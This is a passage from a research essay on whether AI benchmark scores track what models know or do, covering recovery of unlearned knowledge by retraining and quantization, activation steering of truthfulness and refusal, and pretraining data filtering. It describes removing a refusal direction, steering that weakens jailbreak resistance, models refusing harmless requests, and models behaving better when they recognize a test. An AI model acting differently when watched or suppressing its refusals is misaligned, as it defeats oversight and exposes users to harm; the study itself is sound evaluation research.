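For the invented birth years, Deeb and Roger also retrained a control model that had never learned them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, and some of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing may come from picking the best of many training runs. The birth years were also the exception to the main result, because the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the control's recovery rate would be about 31%, which would mean that retraining recovered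 almost nothing after those two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that learning facts in a brief round of fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a model that are easy to reverse. The exception comes from one data set, though, and retraining did restore the facts in an earlier version of it, which listed some names more than once with different birth years. A failure to recover knowledge is also weaker evidence than a success, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if each were hidden in a different place in the model.

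### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that had unlearned the news articles or Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark. When the unlearning method also protected the retain set, the data a model should still know, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

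Rounding with N bits moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, where

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200. The step is then 25 with 4 bits, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. To protect a model's other abilities, unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, and most weights therefore round to the value they would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits the step is only about 1.6, and 8-bit rounding hardly changed the scores.

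This is cleaner evidence than retraining, because the simplest form of rounding uses only the unlearned weights, so any text the rounded model can reproduce must already have been in them. Zhang and colleagues also rounded a control model trained without the target texts. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books matched the real text. The last column applies the correction from the invented example, with the rounded original and the rounded control as the ends of the scale.

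| Model | Full precision | 4-bit | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 | |
| Gradient ascent, outputs on the retain set held steady | 13.0 | 75.6 | 86% |
| NPO, outputs on the retain set held steady | 12.4 | 70.9 | 80% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 73% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6% |

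Despite appearances, the last model's answers to questions about the books' content suggest that it has not truly forgotten the text. Rounding raised its score on those questions from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with 36.8 for the rounded original and 24.1 for the rounded control, a corrected recovery of 76%. The model trained by gradient ascent with no protection for the retain set stayed at zero on both tests, but it also scored zero on retain-set questions, so it had stopped working.

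*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised one of the MUSE scores of SimNPO, a variant of NPO, from 0 to 71.3, but lowered all four of RMU's scores. This result is not enough to show that RMU removes knowledge, because a method can change the weights enough to survive rounding and still leave the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger's retraining brought back most of what RMU had suppressed, although in other models and with other facts. The same caution applies to the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, which makes larger changes to selected parts of the model.

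### When the score does not come back

Some unlearning seems to be permanent, but mostly because it ruins the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, covering scientific abstracts and computer code, and then retrained it on the unlearned material. These are the results for gradient ascent at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

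| Learning rate and test set | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Lower, retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Higher, forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Higher, retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The forget-set score of 80.0% is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model had just trained on that material. The retain-set result is stronger evidence, because accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the retraining did not include that set. The model must therefore have kept most of that ability while its score was close to zero.

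Unlearning appeared to ruin both versions of the model, but only the one unlearned at the higher learning rate was actually ruined. The difference was visible in the activations before any retraining. On Xu and colleagues' measure, the activations had moved by about 12 units at the lower learning rate and 133 at the higher one.

Xu and colleagues also looked for permanent forgetting without general damage. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set dropped from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Unrelated text is also a weak test, since a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", which is fair.

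Xiang and colleagues recovered knowledge without retraining. They compared a model's activations before and after it unlearned facts about TOFU's invented authors, turned the difference into a single direction, and steered the unlearned model along it. This brought back about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. One direction can hardly contain the answers to 40 separate questions, so the models must still have stored most of those answers. Both models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the lasting loss that Deeb and Roger saw with invented birth years does not occur with all fine-tuned facts.

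### What recovery implies for the benchmark

In these experiments, the benchmark score fell and rose again while the stored knowledge stayed largely the same. One might conclude from this that the benchmark is invalid, or that it validly measures accessible knowledge and researchers misread it as a measure of stored knowledge.

Recovery shows that a low score doesn't establish that knowledge is missing, but it doesn't make the benchmark invalid. The realist definition of validity allows for something besides stored knowledge to affect the score, as in Borsboom's example of the mown lawn. It requires that differences in stored knowledge cause differences in scores, and they can. A model that had never learned Deeb and Roger's invented birth years got at most 31.2% of them right, while one that had learned them got 98%.

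Treating the score as a measure of accessible knowledge fits the results better, but the claim is empty if accessible knowledge means whatever a test brings out, because every test would then measure it perfectly. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify the kind of access they mean and show that different tests of it agree. They should also show that stored and accessible knowledge differ in ordinary models, because otherwise the distinction might only be an excuse for a failed benchmark.

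### Knowledge that models do not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for this gap in three ordinary chat models that nobody had put through unlearning. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some way of scoring possible answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

External knowledge is K computed from scores based on the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of saying "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Internal knowledge is K computed from scores that a simple classifier, trained on other questions, assigns using the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is clearly higher than its best external K.

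One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of writing them ordered three pairs correctly, ranking them by the probability of "True" ordered five correctly, and the classifier ordered all eight correctly.

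The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure for every model and every kind of fact. It was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama-3-8B. In 7.2% of cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

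Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the "True" test also shows the model each answer and still did worse than the classifier. The classifier may respond to how plausible an answer sounds as well as to whether the model knows it. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing answers to the same question, many of which the model had proposed. They did not check whether the models also knew related facts.

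If the classifier does detect knowledge, stored and accessible knowledge differ even in models not trained to forget, which supports treating a benchmark score as a measure of access. In every comparison, the "True" test found more knowledge than the probability of writing the answer did, so multiple-choice and written benchmarks may measure different kinds of access. The gap between stored and accessible knowledge was about four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, so a ranking of models by their answers may not match a ranking by what they store.

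### Testing the metrics on known models

Most unlearning studies use a metric to judge whether a model has some knowledge, but Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics themselves on models whose knowledge they had controlled. This is the closest existing experiment to a test of validity under the realist definition, because the researchers vary the attribute and check whether the score changes with it. They compared models that had knowledge of a set of invented authors with matched models that lacked it. Where a model in the first group had been trained on biographies of the invented authors, its counterpart had been trained on biographies of real celebrities. Other counterparts had been trained on the same questions with wrong answers. Because of this matching, differences in familiarity with the format could not by themselves explain why a metric separated the groups.

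Separating these groups was only half of the test. Dorna and colleagues also took about 400 unlearned models and selected, for each metric, those that the metric classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness. They then rounded these models' weights or retrained them on the forgotten facts. Since that retraining teaches the answers, they compared each model with one that was meeting the facts for the first time:

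R = rise in the score of the model new to the facts / rise in the score of the unlearned model

with R capped at 1. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, R is 0.5, which suggests that the metric had overlooked knowledge the model still had. The table gives results for five of the twelve metrics, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Metric | Separates models with and without the facts | Stable under rounding | Stable under retraining |
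|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction Strength performed best overall. It measures how little of the answer the scorer must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. The probability the model assigns to a paraphrased answer was very stable under retraining but poor at separating the groups. Stability alone doesn't make a metric useful, since a metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly stable.

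Lee and colleagues found that the stability scores are flawed because they penalize a metric only when it rises. If rounding garbles a model's writing, its ROUGE score falls regardless of what the model knows, and the formula counts the fall as stability. When Lee and colleagues penalized changes in both directions and compared 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models, Truth Ratio's stability under retraining was only 0.23 and ROUGE's was 0.20. Their own activation-patching score had a stability of 0.90, and it was also the best at separating models that had the facts from models that didn't, at 0.97. For one model that had learned to answer "I don't know", it put average erasure at just 0.076, where 1 means fully erased. Yes-or-no questions were the exception, at 0.624, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes".

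These comparisons favor metrics of stored knowledge, because they define knowledge by what a model was trained on. If a model was trained on an author's biography and stored the facts, but cannot use them to answer questions, ROUGE will give it a low score. Dorna and colleagues' test will count that score as an error, although it would be correct as a measure of accessible knowledge. The scores of 0.79 for ROUGE and 0.97 for activation patching may therefore differ partly because the two metrics measure different attributes. To test a measure of access fairly, researchers would need models that store the same facts and differ only in how easily they can produce them. Deeb and Roger's positive control comes close, since its first layers kept the birth years while its answers changed.

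All the models in Dorna and colleagues' test are also versions of one small Llama model that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. The same experiment on WMDP would require models pretrained with and without the hazardous material.

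## Steering activations to move truthfulness and refusal scores

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model's stored knowledge stays the same. If its benchmark score changes, steering must have changed how the model uses or expresses that knowledge. This makes steering a natural way to test benchmarks that measure dispositions, such as telling the truth or refusing harmful requests.

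### How steering works

Researchers first collect two sets of texts that differ in the attribute of interest, such as questions with true answers and questions with false ones. They run the model on both sets, record its activations at one place in the network, and subtract one average from the other:

d = average activation on true answers − average activation on false answers

While the model processes new text, software adds a multiple of this direction to the activation h at the same place:

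h′ = h + αd

The number α is the dose, which sets how strongly the model is steered. A negative α steers it in the opposite direction, and an α of 0 leaves it unchanged. In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, the activations average (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction d is then (2, −1), and a dose of 0.5 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

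Varying the steering strength α helps rule out coincidence, since a real effect should usually grow with α, at least at first, and reverse when α is negative. Researchers also steer with a random vector of the same length, because any large change to the activations can disturb a model's output.

These checks can show that d affects the score, but not that d represents truth. The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the true answers tend to be longer or to begin with "No," steering along d may make the model write longer answers or say "No" more often. The intervention is then fat-handed, and a higher dose increases the unwanted changes along with the intended one.

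### Truthfulness scores in 2023

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, for example what shape scholars once thought the Earth was. Its developers wanted to catch models repeating falsehoods learned from human text. They tested draft questions on a model and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly. They acknowledge that some of the remaining questions may be hard for other reasons, such as unusual syntax.

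Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to raise scores on this benchmark. They had found that simple classifiers could identify true answers from LLaMA-7B's activations about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced them. The classifiers used activations from attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. The best one was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

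They then steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. At every new token, they added ασθ to each head's output, where θ is the direction from the false average to the true average and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. They set α to 15, which shifted each head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment." Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and informative. The table shows results for two chat models built on LLaMA. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the approximate share of informative answers.

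| Model | True | Informative (approximate) | Main score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 98% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

In LLaMA-7B, steering raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering in a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. The gain therefore came from the specific direction, not from disturbing the model in general. When each method had 5% of the questions to learn from, putting solved examples in the prompt was more effective than steering, with a score of 49.5% compared with 43.5%.

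These models are now old, but researchers still use much the same test. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) splits 81 TruthfulQA questions into one set for finding the steering direction and another for evaluating it. With so few questions, one answer changes the score by more than a percentage point.

### Truthfulness, caution or style

The steered models may have become more truthful, more cautious or more inclined to a style of answer that scores well on TruthfulQA. Li, Patel and colleagues found some evidence of caution. As they steered LLaMA-7B more strongly, it answered "I have no comment" more often, and its main score rose and then fell. In Vicuna, the share of informative answers fell by about 9 points, so uninformative answers could account for roughly 9 points of its 33-point gain in truthfulness. Uninformative answers explain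 almost none of Alpaca's gain.

A change in style is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain. Most of the questions invite a popular falsehood, so a model that had only learned to deny things would often be right. The multiple-choice results also give some reason for doubt. That version scores the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and Alpaca gained only 4 points on it, compared with 33 on the main score. Points on the two tests are not equivalent, but if steering had made Alpaca much better at preferring truth to falsehood, its multiple-choice score should probably have risen more.

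Multiple-choice TruthfulQA also has shortcuts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions by comparing the options, for example by eliminating ones that paraphrased each other. The benchmark's developers responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible.

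The new version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features of its wording, which measure negation, hedging, length and variety of words. A simple classifier given only these features distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

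*BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model that answers correctly without the question may have worked out the question from the options and then answered it as intended, so it isn't necessarily cheating. This could explain part of a result that Namjoo and colleagues cite from Chandak and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model scored 83% on the two-option version from the answers alone. It can't explain how a classifier given only six numbers does better than chance.

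A shortcut's existence doesn't prove that models use it, and a denial is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the shortcut, leaving 476 of 790. On these, the same six features were right only 52.2% of the time. The rankings of 14 models on the full and reduced versions correlated at 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the average correlation with the full version was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets had a lower correlation than the reduced version. The shortcut seems to have had little effect on how these models ranked.

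It may affect steering more, because researchers find the steering direction from the same answers. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on several models' activations for TruthfulQA's true and false answers, much as Li, Patel and colleagues did to choose attention heads. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with reversed wording, where the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of a true one, and on another 131 pairs with natural wording. The table gives accuracy for four of the models; guessing would give 50%.

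| Activations from | Reversed wording, full training set | Reversed wording, cleaned training set | Natural wording, full training set | Natural wording, cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

After training on the full benchmark, the Llama classifier chose the false answer in almost three quarters of the reversed pairs, so it must have learned to classify answers largely by their wording. Cleaning the training set significantly improved accuracy on the reversed pairs for five of the nine models tested.

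A steering direction found from the full benchmark probably contains some of the same preference for negation and hedging. Namjoo and colleagues studied classifiers, though, and did not steer with them. To test this directly, researchers could find one direction from the full benchmark and another from the cleaned pairs, then compare how much each raises scores on questions whose true answers are plain positive statements.

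### Transfer to other tests

If steering makes a model more truthful, it should also help on tests other than the one used to find the steering direction. Li, Patel and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B on three other benchmarks, using the directions they had found with TruthfulQA and the same settings.

| Test | Before | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
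| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, but its score rose by more than 4 points while the stored knowledge stayed the same. Li, Patel and colleagues suggest that the score rose because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's. That would be less encouraging than a general increase in truthfulness.

For the other two tests, GPT-4 wrote the false answers that the model had to reject. False answers written by a language model can have a recognizable style. In HaluEval, a benchmark of such answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. If GPT-4's answers also differed in style from the true ones, steering could have raised the scores by making the model more likely to choose answers in the style of the true ones.

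*Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with a different steering method and concludes that its TruthfulQA directions capture general features of real-world truth. But the paper uses the same multiple-choice format, so any weakness in that format would affect both studies.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) adapts representation misdirection, the technique behind RMU, and compares a direction meant to represent truth with a random one as a control. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the truth direction raised the scores of both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B by an average of 6.6 points, while the random one added 0.1 and 0.4. On written answers, the truth direction added 5.3 and 12.7 points, but that test counts the words an answer shares with reference answers, so a change in phrasing could raise the score.

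A better convergent test is MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, so a mistaken model can still be honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods, using directions found with other scenarios, raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts that the model knew or had in its prompt and smaller for less familiar material, such as statistics. A habit of denial would be unlikely to produce this improvement, since the honest answer depends on what the model believes. The result is evidence that steering can change honesty, but it doesn't show that TruthfulQA measures honesty.

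### Refusal and the judgment of harm

A refusal benchmark measures how many harmful requests a model declines. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each model's activations strongly affects this behavior. Weakening it made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction strengthened, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

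Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents, so the steered model may not have come to represent yoga as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In activations at the end of the user's request, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. In activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

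This gave the researchers one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along either made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No." Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly," while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No," as if the model still classified the request as harmless.

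This last result is weaker than it looks because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the refusal direction might make "No" more probable whatever the model's judgment. A reader raised a related objection to the online post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They could test this by asking the model whether the request is safe, so that "No" would mean harmful. If the steered model answered "Certainly," that would suggest that steering it toward "No" had not changed its judgment.

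Other evidence doesn't depend on that word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmful requests the model had accepted still grouped with other harmful requests, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal readings of harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) extends the comparison to 23 languages. It argues that when models fail to refuse in languages with little training data, they still represent the harm but don't act on it.

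A refusal score can therefore rise or fall while the model's judgment of what is harmful stays the same. This doesn't matter if the benchmark is meant to measure only how often a model refuses. It is a problem if the benchmark's makers interpret the score as a measure of how well the model recognizes harm, because refusal is only how the model acts on that recognition, and two models that recognize harm equally well can score very differently.

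Refusal also affects truthfulness scores. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal and retested their models, the TruthfulQA score of the largest model in each of five families fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points, while scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K changed by at most 1.5 points. Most of the individual falls are within the margin of error, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all five scores would fall only one time in 32. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. TruthfulQA may therefore partly measure the caution that developers train into chat models.

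### Reliability and side effects

A direction that works on one test may fail on another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge cues in the prompt when they explained their reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering was consistently effective on only one of the datasets. Directions from different datasets were moderately similar in that model but had no reliable effect. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction from one dataset worked on others even though it did not point the same way as theirs. Similarity between directions didn't explain when they would transfer, so it is a poor substitute for a manipulation check.

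Steering can also have side effects that the usual control benchmarks don't detect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rely on updated information in its prompt instead of what it remembered. With the difference-of-means method, the target score rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall, but the score on a robustness test that adds distracting material fell from 0.46 to 0.25. Another experiment in the paper steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most ordinary harmful requests, but they consistently became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. A refusal benchmark with only plainly worded requests would not have detected this change.

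Steering can also produce an answer without the beliefs that should go with it. Cao and colleagues used steering to change single facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, applying it only when a detector found that the prompt concerned the edited fact. The models gave the new answer at least 97% of the time even when the prompt cast doubt on it, compared with at most 41% after ROME edits. But on RippleEdits, the steered models correctly answered only about a third of the questions about the subject's other properties. If the detector recognizes the topic and steering then produces the answer, the model will keep giving that answer when the prompt casts doubt on it, whether or not the model believes it.

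A classifier's success at reading an attribute also does not mean that steering can change it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. At the first point, after 1,000 training steps, classifiers could already read the target variable from every model's activations almost perfectly. The models' answers took much longer to reflect it. The largest model's score rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

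Xun then steered each model along the direction that its classifier used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no different effect from steering along random directions. In four of the other five, all early in training, steering made the answers worse. The only improvement was in the largest model after 8,000 steps, and it had disappeared by 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would be expected to pass the threshold by chance, so that improvement may be due to chance. Increasing the steering strength did not help.

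Xun's explanation is that a model can represent a variable long before the later layers use it. Classifiers this accurate so early in training may also have been detecting something obvious in the prompt. The study's limits matter for other uses of steering, because it added only one direction at one place, its tasks were narrow, and Xun rates a replication on two OLMo-2 models as weak. A classifier's direction may also be a poor choice for steering. In Li, Patel and colleagues' experiment, steering along it raised LLaMA-7B's main score to only 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of means.

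Steering a model along a direction from which an attribute can be read does not necessarily change that attribute, so a truthfulness score that stays the same after steering may not be evidence for or against the benchmark.

### Steering against the recognition of a test

Some models recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A high refusal score could then reflect the test situation as much as the model's usual disposition. Recognition of the test is therefore part of the measurement pathway between the disposition and the score. Sutradhar and Roger describe one response, making the model believe it is not being evaluated, and cite work by Hua and colleagues on this. They implanted beliefs through a claim in the prompt, but researchers could also look for an activation direction that distinguishes prompts that look like tests from those that look like ordinary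 use, and steer against it.

In the earlier experiments, researchers changed an attribute, which should move a valid score. Here they change only the measurement pathway, so a valid score should stay the same. If it falls, the original score probably overstated how the model behaves elsewhere.

This conclusion holds only if steering did not weaken refusal directly. One way to check is to apply the same steering to harmful requests that look like ordinary use, where there is little recognition to remove. The figures below are invented.

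| Refusal of harmful requests | Unsteered | Steered, case A | Steered, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that look like tests | 95% | 81% | 81% |
| Prompts that look like ordinary use | 82% | 81% | 68% |

In case A, steering lowers refusal by 14 points on test-like prompts and by 1 point on other prompts, so recognizing the test seems to have raised the model's score by about 13 points. In case B, steering lowers refusal by 14 points on both kinds of prompt. It has apparently weakened refusal itself, and the lower score predicts ordinary behavior no better than the original score did.

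A manipulation check is difficult here. Asking the steered model whether it is being tested may only show that steering changed what it says, much as steering along a refusal direction can change a reply without changing whether the model judges a request harmful. A classifier could instead detect recognition of the test from the activations, but it would have to use a different direction from the one researchers steered along. Otherwise, steering would change the classifier's output even if the model's recognition had not changed.

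The score can also stay the same because the unsteered model never recognized the test. When Sutradhar and Roger first tried their belief-implanting method in safety audits of a small model, they found no benefit. They attribute this to small models often acting as if they already believed the staged scenario. Researchers therefore need evidence that the unsteered model recognized the test before they treat a steady score as good news.

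## Removing or adding material in the pretraining data

Data ablation starts before a model's main training, while fine-tuning, editing, unlearning and steering start after it. Researchers train one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with some material removed, such as papers on dangerous viruses. They keep everything else the same and give both models the same tests.

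Removing material from the pretraining data comes closer to changing the attribute itself than altering the model later does. An unlearned model may still store knowledge that no longer appears in its answers, which is why retraining can recover so much of it. A model never trained on the papers has no such stored knowledge to recover. Nobody has trained it to refuse questions about viruses or scrambled its activations on the topic, so its score can't fall for those reasons. The record of the training data also provides a manipulation check that doesn't rely on a second test.

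A model can still know about a topic after filtering, because filters miss some documents and models can work things out from what remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether harmless text can teach a dangerous capability in practice.

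Researchers also replace the removed text with other text or with repeats, so the two models' training data differs by an addition as well as a removal. Cost limits these experiments too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small synthetic testbed because repeating its experiment in natural language, with many mixtures of training data, would have been too expensive. Studies of larger models often train only one model per condition, so researchers can't tell how much of a difference comes from the random seed.

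### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on the knowledge behind WMDP's biosecurity questions. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens made up an "annealing" stage with more scientific papers and question-and-answer material.

The filter had up to two stages. In the first, a language model extracted technical terms from WMDP's hazardous papers to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly." The blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared those that looked harmless.

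The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every caught document. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

On labeled examples, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents with the target knowledge. But in the more varied of two test sets, only 44% of the documents it flagged had that knowledge. The strong filter must therefore have removed a good deal of ordinary biology text too.

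O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP's biosecurity questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest option answers 46% of them correctly. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. The researchers therefore built two new versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other uses the cloze format, which doesn't show the model the options. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense in that format, such as those with the option "Both A and C."

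| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze version, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

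Random guessing scores 25% on all these tests. The biosecurity scores fell and the general scores hardly changed, as expected if the benchmark scores depend on the missing knowledge.

The new versions also change how models compare. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, scored 61.0% on the full benchmark, eight points more than the unfiltered model. On the cloze version, the two scored nearly the same, at 36.2% and 36.3%.

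### Checking that the knowledge was missing

The filter might have removed multiple-choice exercises along with the biology, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

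They also retrained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. For comparison, they included an unfiltered model trained with circuit breaking, a later form of training that, like RMU, disrupts the activations that harmful text produces. Its biosecurity scores soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change, which suggests that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers themselves, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. Such training teaches the knowledge directly, so one would expect a model that starts without it to improve slowly.

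In another test, Claude wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer, so they could understand questions about biological threats and were willing to answer them. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly even with the abstract. Circuit breaking changes more than what a model knows, so a low score after it is harder to interpret.

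The main weakness is the small number of training runs. On LAMBADA, a test of reading comprehension, the weak-filter model scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model 47.1%, but the unfiltered model scored 51.9% in another evaluation in the same paper. Differences of several points can evidently arise for reasons other than the filter. The biosecurity result is more reliable because O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of filters and all four gave similar scores, between 34.0% and 36.8% on the 868 questions.

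### What an ignorant model can still answer

The strong-filter model still scored 39.9% on the full benchmark, well above guessing. Suppose that a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/4

The value of s is about 20% for the strong-filter model and about 37% for the unfiltered model. On this simple account, more than half of the questions the unfiltered model could answer did not require the material the filter removed.

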